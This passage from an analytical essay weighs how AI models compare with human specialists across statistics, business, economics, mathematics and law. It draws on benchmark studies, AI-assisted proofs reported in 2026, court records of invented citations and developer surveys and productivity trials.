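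The choice of method explains most of this. The eight respectable programs all used an existing software package, written by people, for a technique called causal forests. The nine that ran without that package tried to reweight the data with code written from scratch, and they included all five disasters. None of the 20 tried Bayesian additive regression trees, a technique that has consistently been among the best for this kind of task. Its record is in the published literature, so the omission was not due to missing tacit knowledge. The model may well have been able to describe the technique if asked.

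The comparison was somewhat unfair to the model. A team of statisticians would test its program before entering a competition, but the model apparently hadn't, since three of its programs crashed. Errors in the billions are easy to spot, and any competent user would discard those programs. An RMSE of 3 might be more dangerous, because it is large enough to ruin a study but doesn't look absurd. Perrett and colleagues doubt that people will reliably catch such mistakes. They cite an outage at Amazon's cloud service caused by errors in AI-written code, and a leading law firm that cited invented cases in court filings. Even the eight good programs estimated uncertainty less well than most of the statisticians' programs, because their "95 percent" ranges contained the true effect too rarely.

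The statisticians also chose to enter a competition and presumably submitted their best work. The scores of twenty first drafts by the same statisticians would have a spread larger than 0.029, though this probably wouldn't come close to explaining the gap.

### Counting wins

The repair example also shows how a blind comparison can mislead. The model's estimate was closer in nine cases out of ten, so a judge who picked the better estimate each time would give it a win rate of 90 percent.

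GDPval, which Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2025, relies on this kind of judging. It covers 44 occupations, from lawyers to nurses. Experienced professionals supply tasks from their own work and a finished product for each, such as a report or a spreadsheet. Other professionals in the same occupation then compare that product with a model's, without knowing which is which. In the first results, from September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied on 47.6 percent of the tasks. Perrett and colleagues cite a later score of 74.9 percent for GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025.

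This remarkable rise is evidence against a simple version of the B+ picture, since the judges and the models' human competitors were all practitioners. But the score counts a tie as a success and doesn't measure how bad the remaining quarter of the work was. An employer would need to know whether those reports were slightly clumsy or contained a disastrous error.

FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, measures models against a fixed standard instead. It tests whether the maintainer of a software project would merge a model's change (accept it into the project). Maintainers can reject working code, for instance if it is hard to read or doesn't fit the rest of the project. In November, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 49.1 percent, the highest in its comparison. Maintainers also reject changes from human programmers, so only a human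 score on the same tasks would show whether the model does better than people.

### Executive decisions

Specialists beat the models most clearly on business decisions. For *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 people with experience in European business wrote 413 questions based on cases they had worked on. Each question is about 200 words long and has a checklist of five to ten points that a good answer should cover. Six models answered without tools or extra documents. Two experts graded each answer without knowing its source. They marked it against the checklist and rated qualities such as reasoning and knowledge of local rules on a scale from 1 to 5. An answer passed if it averaged at least 3 on the scale and covered at least 60 percent of the checklist.

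Claude Fable 5 did best of the six models, passing on 56.9 percent of the questions. The paper's main table lists a pass rate of 92.4 percent for human experts, but the experts answered only 33 of the questions. On those 33, Claude Fable 5 passed 39.4 percent and GPT-5.5 passed 33.3 percent. The experts therefore led Claude Fable 5 by 53 points on the same questions, compared with 35.5 points in the main table.

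The experts who answered, however, were the people who had written the questions and the checklists. They knew exactly what the graders would be looking for. The detailed scores suggest that this mattered a great deal:

| Measure, on the same 33 questions | Human experts | Claude Fable 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of checklist covered | 94.9% | 54.8% |
| Average quality score (1 to 5) | 4.33 | 4.04 |
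| Share of questions on which graders ranked it first | 74.2% | 9.1% |

The experts were only slightly ahead on general quality but far ahead on the checklist, where knowing the marking scheme would help most. The rankings strongly favour the experts, and the graders did not write the answers. But the graders also used the checklist, so it may have influenced their preferences.

In one published example, the head of a German grocery chain wants a one-page memo recommending one of three plans, two of which involve a major expansion into Italy. A model recommended the third, to invest mainly in the German stores and run a small trial in Italy, and explained why the others would cost too much or bring in too little. One grader gave it 2 of the 8 points on the checklist, and the other gave it 1.5. The missing points probably included the political risk of job cuts and a breakdown of spending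 for each of the five years, neither of which was requested in the question. Perhaps any seasoned executive would know that a supervisory board expects these things, in which case the checklist measured valuable professional judgement. Or perhaps they were just what the checklist's author had in mind. The graders also disagreed about the rest of the answer, giving it 5 and 2 for how practical its plan was.

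Arnal and colleagues could settle much of this by having a second expert answer each question without seeing the checklist. If those experts also passed about 90 percent of the time, the checklists would reflect a standard the profession shares. If they passed half the time, Claude Fable 5 would be about as good as they are.

The choice of questions also lowered the models' scores. Writers had to revise each question or its checklist until Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, covered at most 60 percent of the points, which took about 30 attempts on average. As with Humanity's Last Exam, the scores therefore don't measure how often models fall short on the questions executives normally ask.

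### Agreement with a panel

When questions have no answer key, researchers sometimes compare a model's answers with those of a panel of specialists. The Clark Center at the University of Chicago regularly asks leading academic economists whether they agree with statements about economic policy. In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) gave 885 of these statements to 15 models, which had to choose one of five options from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". They counted an answer as accurate if it matched the panel's most common answer.

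The models' accuracy ranged from 45.2 percent for Grok 4.1 to 64.6 percent for Gemini 3.0 Flash. Gürdal and Torul conclude that models' apparent expertise is often an illusion that depends on how densely the training data cover a subject. But in one of their tables, the individual economists matched the panel's most common answer 52.4 percent of the time, less often than 13 of the 15 models.

The test rewards reproducing the prevailing opinion, which a model trained on a large body of text is well placed to do. The economists each gave a personal opinion and were free to disagree with colleagues, so the result doesn't mean that Gemini 3.0 Flash is a better economist than they are. It supports the claim that models know a field's common material well, but it can't show whether they would be right where the majority is wrong.

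Gürdal and Torul also found that models did worse on statements that divided the economists. Part of this drop is arithmetic, because economists' own accuracy must also fall on divisive questions. If a panel splits 40, 35 and 25 percent among three options, only 40 percent of its members match the most common answer.

The models agreed with one another more often than the economists did. Two models gave the same answer 69 percent of the time on average, compared with 39 percent for two economists. On the most contested third of the statements, the figures were 61 and 31 percent. Someone who consults three chatbots may therefore not hear about a dispute that three economists would probably reveal. The models also gave less emphatic answers, choosing "strongly agree" 0.1 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for the economists.

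*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested models on assessing evidence rather than giving an opinion. Seven specialists at a South African university, in fields such as oncology and virology, judged 24 papers on whether a virus related to one found in mice might cause breast cancer. Three specialists read each paper and filled in a long questionnaire. The researchers then added a model's answers to theirs and checked whether agreement within the group fell. With GPT-5 it did not, so by this measure the model behaved like one more specialist. Two Gemini models were too lenient and often judged that a paper met criteria for a cause of cancer when the specialists thought it hadn't.

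All the models were weaker at judging a study's methods and spotting contradictions within a paper. The researchers could not compare the models' error rates on these tasks with the specialists'.

### What separates the wins from the losses

| Work | Who did better | People in the comparison | What decided the right answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard diagnoses | AI system | Generalist physicians | The final diagnosis |
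| Maintenance questions | Best models, narrowly | Practitioners without certification | Rules written by certified engineers |
| Economic statements | Most models | Leading economists | The panel's most common answer |
| Papers on a possible cancer virus | Neither | Specialist clinicians and scientists | Agreement among specialists |
| Estimating treatment effects | Specialists | PhD-level statisticians | The true effects, known from simulation |
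| Executive decisions | Specialists | The authors of the questions | Checklists by the same authors |

The studies differ as much in the people they compare with the models as in the tasks. In diagnosis and maintenance, the models beat people who work near the field but don't specialize in the problem at hand, while in statistics and business they lost to specialists. This is what the B+ picture predicts, but six studies are too few to establish it, and GDPval is a substantial counterexample. Claude Fable 5 was among the best models available when it fell short on the executive decisions, so the losses aren't confined to old models.

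Having all the necessary information in the prompt seems to help models, but it does not by itself bring them level with specialists. It is a popular explanation for why models do well, and it fits the results on the maintenance questions and the cancer papers. When De Silva and colleagues removed the equipment description from their prompts, accuracy fell by 9 to 10 percent in three models. MAI-DxO had to request its information, but the simulated patient could supply it. However, the statisticians and the executives worked from the same written instructions as the models and still did better.

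Checkable answers are a better guide, but it matters who can check them and when. In the statistics competition, the organisers could check answers against the true effects, but nobody writing a program could. A model that can test its work as it goes has a large advantage, because it can discard its failures before anyone sees them. The extreme case is mathematics, where AI has proved results that specialists had failed to prove for decades. A model that could run its statistical programs on practice data might likewise have avoided most of the severe failures that Perrett and colleagues found.

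Local context is harder to assess. The EuroExec questions depend by design on European conditions, such as the role of works councils in German firms. Yet local rules and customs were among the models' stronger areas, and reasoning was the weakest. A model can learn the rules about works councils because they are written down, but what a particular board expects or a particular maintainer dislikes may not be. FrontierCode 2.0 comes closer to testing this kind of context. Such context may also help explain why, in a trial in early 2025, AI tools slowed experienced developers down on their own projects.

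Models had trouble with the remaining tasks, which required judgement, such as choosing a method, deciding which risks to raise with a board and assessing whether a study's design supports its conclusion. Marking is least reliable on these tasks, because specialists usually define the right answers as well as competing against the models. The statistics competition is the exception. Choosing a method there took judgement, but simulated data showed objectively which choices worked, and the specialists still won.

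## Research results that go beyond the specialists

The "B+ student" picture no longer fits AI models in at least two fields, mathematics and theoretical computer science. During 2026 they proved results that specialists had sought for decades, which a student who knew only the common material could not have done. Some of the answers were the opposite of what most specialists had expected.

### How assessments changed

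Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. He compared the experience to advising a "mediocre, but not completely incompetent" graduate student. The model could solve a hard problem with plenty of hints, but didn't come up with the key ideas itself.

A year later Scott Aaronson, who had given GPT-4 a B on an exam in 2023, got stuck on a proof about quantum complexity classes, which group problems by how hard they are for quantum computers. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Aaronson describes asking GPT-5 for help. After five minutes it gave a confident, plausible answer that he could tell was wrong. He explained why, and after a few more rounds the model produced something useful. Aaronson was fairly sure that he and a colleague could have solved the problem themselves in a week or two. This still fits the B+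 picture, because the exchange depended on a specialist who could spot the errors.

Also in 2025, Tao, Javier Gómez-Serrano and others tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved on the best known result for 23, equalled it for 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano noted that an expert in the right area might have obtained any one of these results. But no single expert could easily match the range of areas.

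In January 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt put models at "about the level of a contest problem", a view that was obsolete by May, according to The Algorithmic Bridge. That summer an Anthropic employee asked a research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which says that the points where a certain function equals zero all lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. Claude failed, but it made progress on a related problem. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that it raised the proven minimum share of these points on the line from 41.6 percent to 67.2 percent.

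In September OpenAI's model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, this was only the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved. The same month, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that "the wild prophecies have come true", recalling that even sceptical computer scientists used to say that AI solving such a problem would be a sign that it was time to panic.

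### Three results from the autumn of 2026

The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers. The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network, and the usual methods take about n³ steps for n points. Theorists had hypothesised that no method could lower either exponent, and had used this to argue that many other problems were hard too. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both hypotheses with methods that take about n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps. For a billion numbers, the lower 3SUM exponent saves less than 2 percent of the steps, and overheads would probably cancel that out. The result still matters because the hypotheses ruled out any such saving.

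An unreleased Anthropic model found the underlying method after an employee asked it to verify and improve some cryptographic schemes that relied on a related problem being hard. It instead found a faster way to solve that problem, in a session of 16 million tokens (words or pieces of words) with no human input. The method multiplies two long, thin tables of numbers but skips calculations that contribute only to unneeded entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had already tried this approach with other algebraic identities and failed. The model used an identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981.

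The two specialists simplified and strengthened the method and extended it to other problems. They replaced part of the model's argument with known reductions, which are ways of turning one problem into another. Theorists had devised many of these to show that problems were hard, but the specialists used them to apply the speed-up to more problems. A follow-up, *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026), appeared the same month.

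OpenAI's models settled an even older question, about how quickly a computer can multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers, called matrices. The school method takes about n³ steps. Volker Strassen found a faster one in the late 1960s, and decades of work brought the exponent down to about 2.37. The exponent can't be lower than 2, because the answer has n² entries. In October OpenAI released a proof that an exponent of 9/4 is achievable, and in November a proof that no lower exponent is. For tables with 10,000 rows, an exponent of 9/4 reduces the school method's trillion steps to about a billion, ignoring constant factors, which can be enormous.

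Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the exponent was 2. Aaronson had doubted this, but never expected that disproving it would be much easier than settling P versus NP, the most famous open question in computer science. Andreas Maier reported in November 2026 that outside researchers had since re-proved the faster method.

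The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is also a statement about prime numbers. Around a large number x, roughly one number in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up these chances gives an estimate of how many primes there are up to a number n. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives a plain version of the hypothesis, which is that this estimate is never wrong by much more than the square root of n. Up to a million, the estimate is about 78,630 and the true count is 78,498. The error is about 130, well below 1,000, the square root of a million.

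Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, joint work with Claude, on 20 November 2026. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge chose the direction, starting in an easier setting and then moving to one where two ideas seemed likely to combine. By his account, Claude supplied a vital idea near the end.

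They released the proof as 17.4 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians used several checking programs to confirm the next day that all the steps were valid. Alpöge also tried to produce a version for human readers, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the Lean code to 76,000 lines. Aaronson still expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves.

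These are the best-known of many more cases. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The most solved in any earlier year was four.

The count doesn't suggest that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, even though a single number can refute a claim about all numbers and a computer can try a great many. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results from the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives a similar share, 21 percent, for the 372 results that OpenAI released on 6 October.

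### Why ordinary answers still contain errors

A chat answer is usually a single unchecked attempt, while a research system can work for hours and discard its failures. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. Someone who asks once will almost certainly get a wrong answer. But if the model makes 500 attempts and a checker accepts only correct ones, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^500, or more than 99 percent.

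This works only if the checker is very strict. On average, the 500 attempts would include five correct answers. If the checker also let through 5 percent of the wrong ones, about 25 of those would pass, and five out of six accepted answers would be wrong. This is why Lean helps. As Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, it is a far stricter test than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing.

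OpenAI's October results also used more computing than everyday questions do. They took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing each, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at 1 million to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000. Few people would spend that much on a question about a tax deduction. More computing also can't supply a missing fact, such as the county of the disputed farm in AA-Omniscience's Arkansas question.

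Published results also leave out most of the failures. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems, and the 372 results cover about 9 percent of them. Only 63 percent of the 372 are complete solutions, and most of the others settle special cases. Solving even 5 percent of such problems is extraordinary, but an accountant would stop using a chatbot that gave usable answers to only 9 percent of questions. A list of solved problems makes models look better than they are, the opposite of the bias in Humanity's Last Exam, which selected questions that models got wrong.

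A single paper can contain both a breakthrough and the faults that specialists complain about. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems even a good approximate answer is too hard to compute. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had worked towards a proof for many years, and Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports her complaint that the paper is too badly written to get through without an AI's help. Its citations are often irrelevant, and it invokes earlier work without explaining why known impossibility results don't apply. The proof has a Lean certificate, but Lean doesn't check whether the citations are relevant or the explanation can be followed.

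### Does ability follow checkability?

One explanation for these successes is that models do well where their answers can be checked, however rare the material is. This would replace the frequency account, which ties ability to how often something appears in the training data.

There is some evidence that AI models can use rare material. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a personal trick of replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a different branch of mathematics. Sauer had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended that work in another paper. The trick and both papers appear in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that Sauer considers as different as they could be. The model may have found the papers by searching, but it still had to recognise that they were relevant, which the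 2024 systems failed to do when physicists asked them about superconductors.

Checking makes the published results more reliable. According to Aaronson, when Alpöge announced the Riemann proof, nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, though people had retracted several without one. Only 42 percent of OpenAI's October results came with a complete certificate. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others, though Leech and colleagues say repairs are normal in frontier mathematics. Lean verifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to confirm that the statement matches the original problem. Nobody had yet done so for the October results when Leech and colleagues wrote.

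None of this shows that checkability determines what models can do. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have been as easy to check in August, when Claude failed to find one, as in November. Something else must have changed, perhaps the model, the amount of computing or the human guidance. Most of the roughly 4,000 problems that OpenAI tried remained unsolved, although a proof of any of them could also have been checked.

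A discovery doesn't require a proof checker either. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. In November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method for finding one in time proportional to the size of the network, without relying on random choices. This had been a major open problem for decades. According to Aaronson's *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), they credit GPT-6.2 Astra with the main ideas, and verified and simplified the argument themselves. Alman and Vassilevska Williams likewise had a complete paper before Anthropic checked its main results in Lean. Specialists have also worked through an AI proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). These cases are consistent with the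 rule if checking by people counts, since specialists can go through a proof line by line.

How easily answers can be checked explains results outside mathematics less well. No program can confirm a diagnosis from a patient's symptoms alone, yet Microsoft's system diagnosed hard cases far better than generalist physicians. Models also won or tied on most of the tasks in GDPval, where professionals judged reports and spreadsheets that had no single right answer. Yet models sometimes get questions wrong that anyone can check, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

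The rule is more accurate if it is based on what a model can check while it is still working. A false step in a proof can lead to a contradiction, which gives the model a chance to notice the error and go back. If a model names the wrong county, the error shows up only when someone checks the court record. In programming, a model can test whether its code works but not whether a maintainer will accept it. This may partly explain why the leading model in Anthropic's FrontierCode comparison scored below 50 percent in the same month that Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis.

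## What practitioners report from their work

Most professional work isn't open for anyone to check the way an AI proof is. When someone uses a chatbot on a contract or an old piece of software, often only that person knows how well it did. Much of the evidence for the B+ picture therefore comes from practitioners, through individual accounts, surveys, and court records of mistakes that lawyers failed to catch. In software, researchers have also timed people at work and compared the results with those people's own impressions.

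### Individual accounts

In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude in April to summarise a paper on poetry and environmental change that Illingworth had written with Kirsten Jack in 2018. Claude replied that the paper proved poetry boosts memory by 27 percent. Illingworth and Jack had run poetry workshops with two community groups and analysed the poems to learn what the participants thought about environmental change. They had not studied memory, and the figure appears nowhere in the paper.

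This is good evidence that a leading model could still invent a finding in spring 2026, because anyone can check the paper. Illingworth gives no count of accurate summaries, so we can't tell how often this happens. The cause is also unclear. Claude misread the paper if it had the text, but if it was working from memory, it may have filled a gap in its knowledge with a plausible guess, as the frequency account would predict for a little-discussed paper.

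Illingworth has since found that newer models are much better and have almost stopped inventing references. The usual problem now is that they overstate what a real source says, for instance by presenting a correlation as a cause. Illingworth cites a 2025 comparison of 4,900 AI summaries with the original texts. In one part of it, AI summaries of medical articles were nearly five times as likely as experts' summaries to contain broad generalisations, though Claude models generally stayed close to the originals. A reader can't catch this kind of error just by confirming that the source exists.

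In early 2025, the technology analyst Benedict Evans made a related complaint about Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes long reports. OpenAI had published a sample report on smartphone markets, a subject Evans knows well. For Japan, the report relied partly on a source that measures web traffic, which is a poor guide to how many people own each kind of phone. An analyst would know this, but a newcomer seeing the cited figure would not.

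Luis Villa, a lawyer who also writes about programming, generalises from his own experience in *Of Monsters, Men, and Lawyers*. He compares a general-purpose model to an English student "who has read a lot of true-crime novels" and has picked up legal terms without quite knowing what they mean. He finds that the model often fails or does superficial work if a lawyer simply tells it to do a task, but that if the lawyer explains the task in detail, it is fairly reliable, more so than a real undergraduate.

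Skycak's *An LLM is like a Well-Read, Skilled Junior* similarly compares the model to a junior colleague. The model can help brainstorm and build something that a person has fully specified. But somebody has to turn the ideas into a specification, which Skycak says is 99 percent of the work at a senior enough level. Much of the necessary context isn't public. Without guidance, a junior may be pleased with a finished product that doesn't solve the problem.

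Villa and Skycak agree that models do better once someone spells out the task, but Villa is more optimistic about how much people will spell out. Villa argues that writing instructions takes time, so it is worthwhile only for tasks that come up often. A firm that reviews similar leases every day can justify spending a week on instructions, while a lawyer who meets a question once in 15 years will do the work by hand. This would make models weaker on rare specialist tasks, even if the training data covered the relevant law well, because nobody would have written instructions for them.

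Such comparisons are useful as hypotheses, but they can go out of date quickly. In August 2025 the biologist Claus Wilke argued that models fell short of PhD-level work partly because research involves facts that few people have encountered or written about. FlowingData, which quoted him, added that most people would rather have "a diligent intern" anyway. Within about a year, models were solving problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

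### Invented citations in court

Court decisions are a more systematic record, because they don't depend on someone choosing to write about a bad experience. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a public database of them called *AI Hallucination Cases*. He says a case generally qualifies only if a court or tribunal found, or implied, that a party had relied on material a model made up. The made-up material is usually a citation to a case that doesn't exist. An opponent's allegation isn't enough, although he makes some exceptions where a court discussed AI use without confirming it.

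The database listed 206 cases in July 2025, according to NPR (2025), and 1,545 on 4 June 2026, according to *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). The software company Vaquill reports that it had 2,184 by 10 October, 1,492 of them in the United States. The list grew by about four cases a day up to June and about five a day after that.

Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes an ordinary case. A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found AI-generated authorities in a brief and ruled that three lawyers had violated rules of professional conduct. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them. The third, who had received the brief at the last minute, took responsibility for its errors but was not fined.

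AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered a three-hour course on using AI, but granted part of the lawyer's motion. Charlotin told AFP that lawyers sometimes win despite hallucinations in their briefs because they were right on the merits.

Cases that make headlines are often more extreme. ChatGPT invented police testimony in an appeal against a murder conviction, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports that a Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings.

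These counts can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write. The 2,184 cases would be about 1.1 percent of 200,000 filings, but only about 0.011 percent of 20 million. The number of cases is also too low, since it includes only errors that a court noticed and wrote about. Charlotin told NPR that there were probably "many, many, many more".

The list's growth can't show that models are getting worse, either, because more people may be using chatbots for legal work and judges may have become better at spotting invented cases. In roughly the same period, leading models became much less likely to give wrong answers on AA-Omniscience.

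The database also mostly captures invented cases, which a judge can discover by looking them up. If a lawyer relies on a chatbot's misreading of a real case, the result looks like an ordinary bad argument, and nobody may ask where it came from. Yet most of the errors that Magesh and colleagues described in legal research tools were misreadings of this kind. The database is strong evidence that invented authorities keep reaching judges, including from professionals who could have checked them, but it provides little information about the quality of the rest of the legal work.

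### What surveys ask

Surveys can reach people who would never write about their experience, but the results depend heavily on the question. In the programming website Stack Overflow's annual survey, the share of developers who use AI tools rose from 44 percent in 2023 to 79 percent in 2025, according to the site's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* reports that the share who trust the tools' accuracy fell from 43 percent in 2024 to 33 percent in 2025.

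Stack Overflow (2025) found that 46 percent of developers distrusted the accuracy of AI tools in their work, a larger share than trusted it. Among developers with over ten years' experience, 21 percent highly distrusted it, compared with 17.5 percent of those with one to five years. This fits the B+ picture, but the difference is small. The most common frustration, which 66 percent reported, was solutions that were "almost right, but not quite".

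A year later, Stack Overflow (2026) announced that more than 87 percent of respondents had some level of trust in AI's output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". (Its 2025 results say 33 percent.) But it had changed the question. It no longer mentioned accuracy, and most of the new answers described conditions under which a developer would trust AI:

| Answer in 2026 | Share of respondents |
| --- | --- |
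| Trust it when the output is easy to verify | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Don't trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or don't use AI tools | 0.5% |

The 87 percent is the sum of all the answers that begin with "trust". A developer who distrusted the accuracy of AI tools in 2025 could have chosen the most popular of these answers in 2026 without changing their mind. Stack Overflow also asked in both years how favourable developers were to using AI tools, with similar answers to choose from. The favourable share rose from 60 to 62 percent and the unfavourable share from 20 to about 22 percent, so there is little sign of a large change in opinion.

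Fewer than one developer in 14 trusts AI with important decisions, but almost half trust it when they can easily check the result. Developers' habits seem to match these answers. Among those who use AI for development, 67 percent generate code in familiar areas and 61 percent debug with it, but only 20 percent use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). These developers often use AI in their own field, where they are best placed to find its mistakes, although the B+ picture suggests that a chatbot should be most useful outside the user's field.

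The survey had 30,903 respondents in 2026, but fewer than half answered the question about trust. The sample also may not be representative, despite its size. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* explains that Stack Overflow promotes the survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list. Frequent users of the site are therefore more likely to see it, and developers who have stopped visiting because a chatbot answers their questions may be underrepresented.

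The software company Atlassian found that the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68 to 26 percent in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Models improved a great deal over that year, so the tools probably didn't become that much less helpful. Developers may have begun to count the time they spend checking and correcting AI's work, or the two samples may have differed.

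For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 mathematics graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70 percent said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all of them answered before OpenAI released hundreds of results on 6 October. They were reporting their career prospects, which also depend on funding and the job market, rather than rating the quality of AI's answers. But it is hard to imagine so many young specialists becoming this pessimistic so quickly if they still thought of AI as a B+ student.

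To get more careful estimates of how much AI helps, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. They included software engineers, researchers, academics and PhD students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. But when asked how much more valuable their work had become, respondents gave median answers of only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. METR (2026) suggests that people use AI for extra tasks that are quick but not very important. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week without advancing the project much.

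METR doubts that even the lower figures are accurate. It examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both were exaggerating. Only about 2 percent of the people it emailed took part, so the sample may also be unrepresentative. METR's own employees, whom it also surveyed, reported smaller gains than any other group, probably in part because they knew the results of METR's direct measurements of such gains.

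### Perceived and measured speed

METR ran that trial in early 2025. According to Willison, it recruited 16 experienced developers who worked on their own open-source projects. The developers listed tasks they planned to do, METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI, and the developers recorded how long each one took. Because chance decided which tasks allowed AI, a systematic difference in time between the two groups should be due to the tools.

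Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (95 percent confidence interval, 2 to 39 percent), but the developers believed, on average, that AI had shortened them by about 20 percent.

These developers were specialists in their own projects, which were on average over ten years old and contained more than a million lines of code. Many of the projects also had strict style rules. A developer who has worked on such a project for years knows where a change belongs and what the other maintainers will accept. The AI tools of early 2025 had to work most of this out from the code, and developers spent time correcting the tools' attempts. The result fits the B+ picture, but wouldn't necessarily apply to someone starting a new project in an unfamiliar language.

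A practitioner's report of a specific error is more trustworthy than the same person's estimate of how much AI helps overall. The developers in the trial had done the tasks themselves and were still wrong about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down. To judge the time saved, they had to guess how long the work would have taken without AI. Illingworth's claim that the 27 percent figure was invented required no such guess, because the summary could be checked against the paper.

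In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, in which 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones completed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI shortened tasks by 18 percent for the original developers and by 4 percent for the new ones. Both estimates are compatible with no effect, since the confidence intervals run from 38 percent faster to 9 percent slower for the original group and from 15 percent faster to 9 percent slower for the new one.

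METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of those who did said they had held back some tasks because METR might require them to be done without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged some people from taking part. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

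Holding back even a few tasks from a trial can hide most of the benefit of AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Two would each take 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI, while the other eight would each take 5 hours by hand and 4.8 with AI. If the developer submits only the eight, the measured saving will be 4 percent. Across all ten, AI would cut the total from 80 hours to 42.4, a saving of 47 percent.

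Developers seem to have some idea of where AI helps. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) reanalysed the data and estimated that AI sped up work by 6 percent overall, and by 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially. Developers made these predictions before they knew whether they could use AI on the task, so the outcome can't have influenced the predictions.

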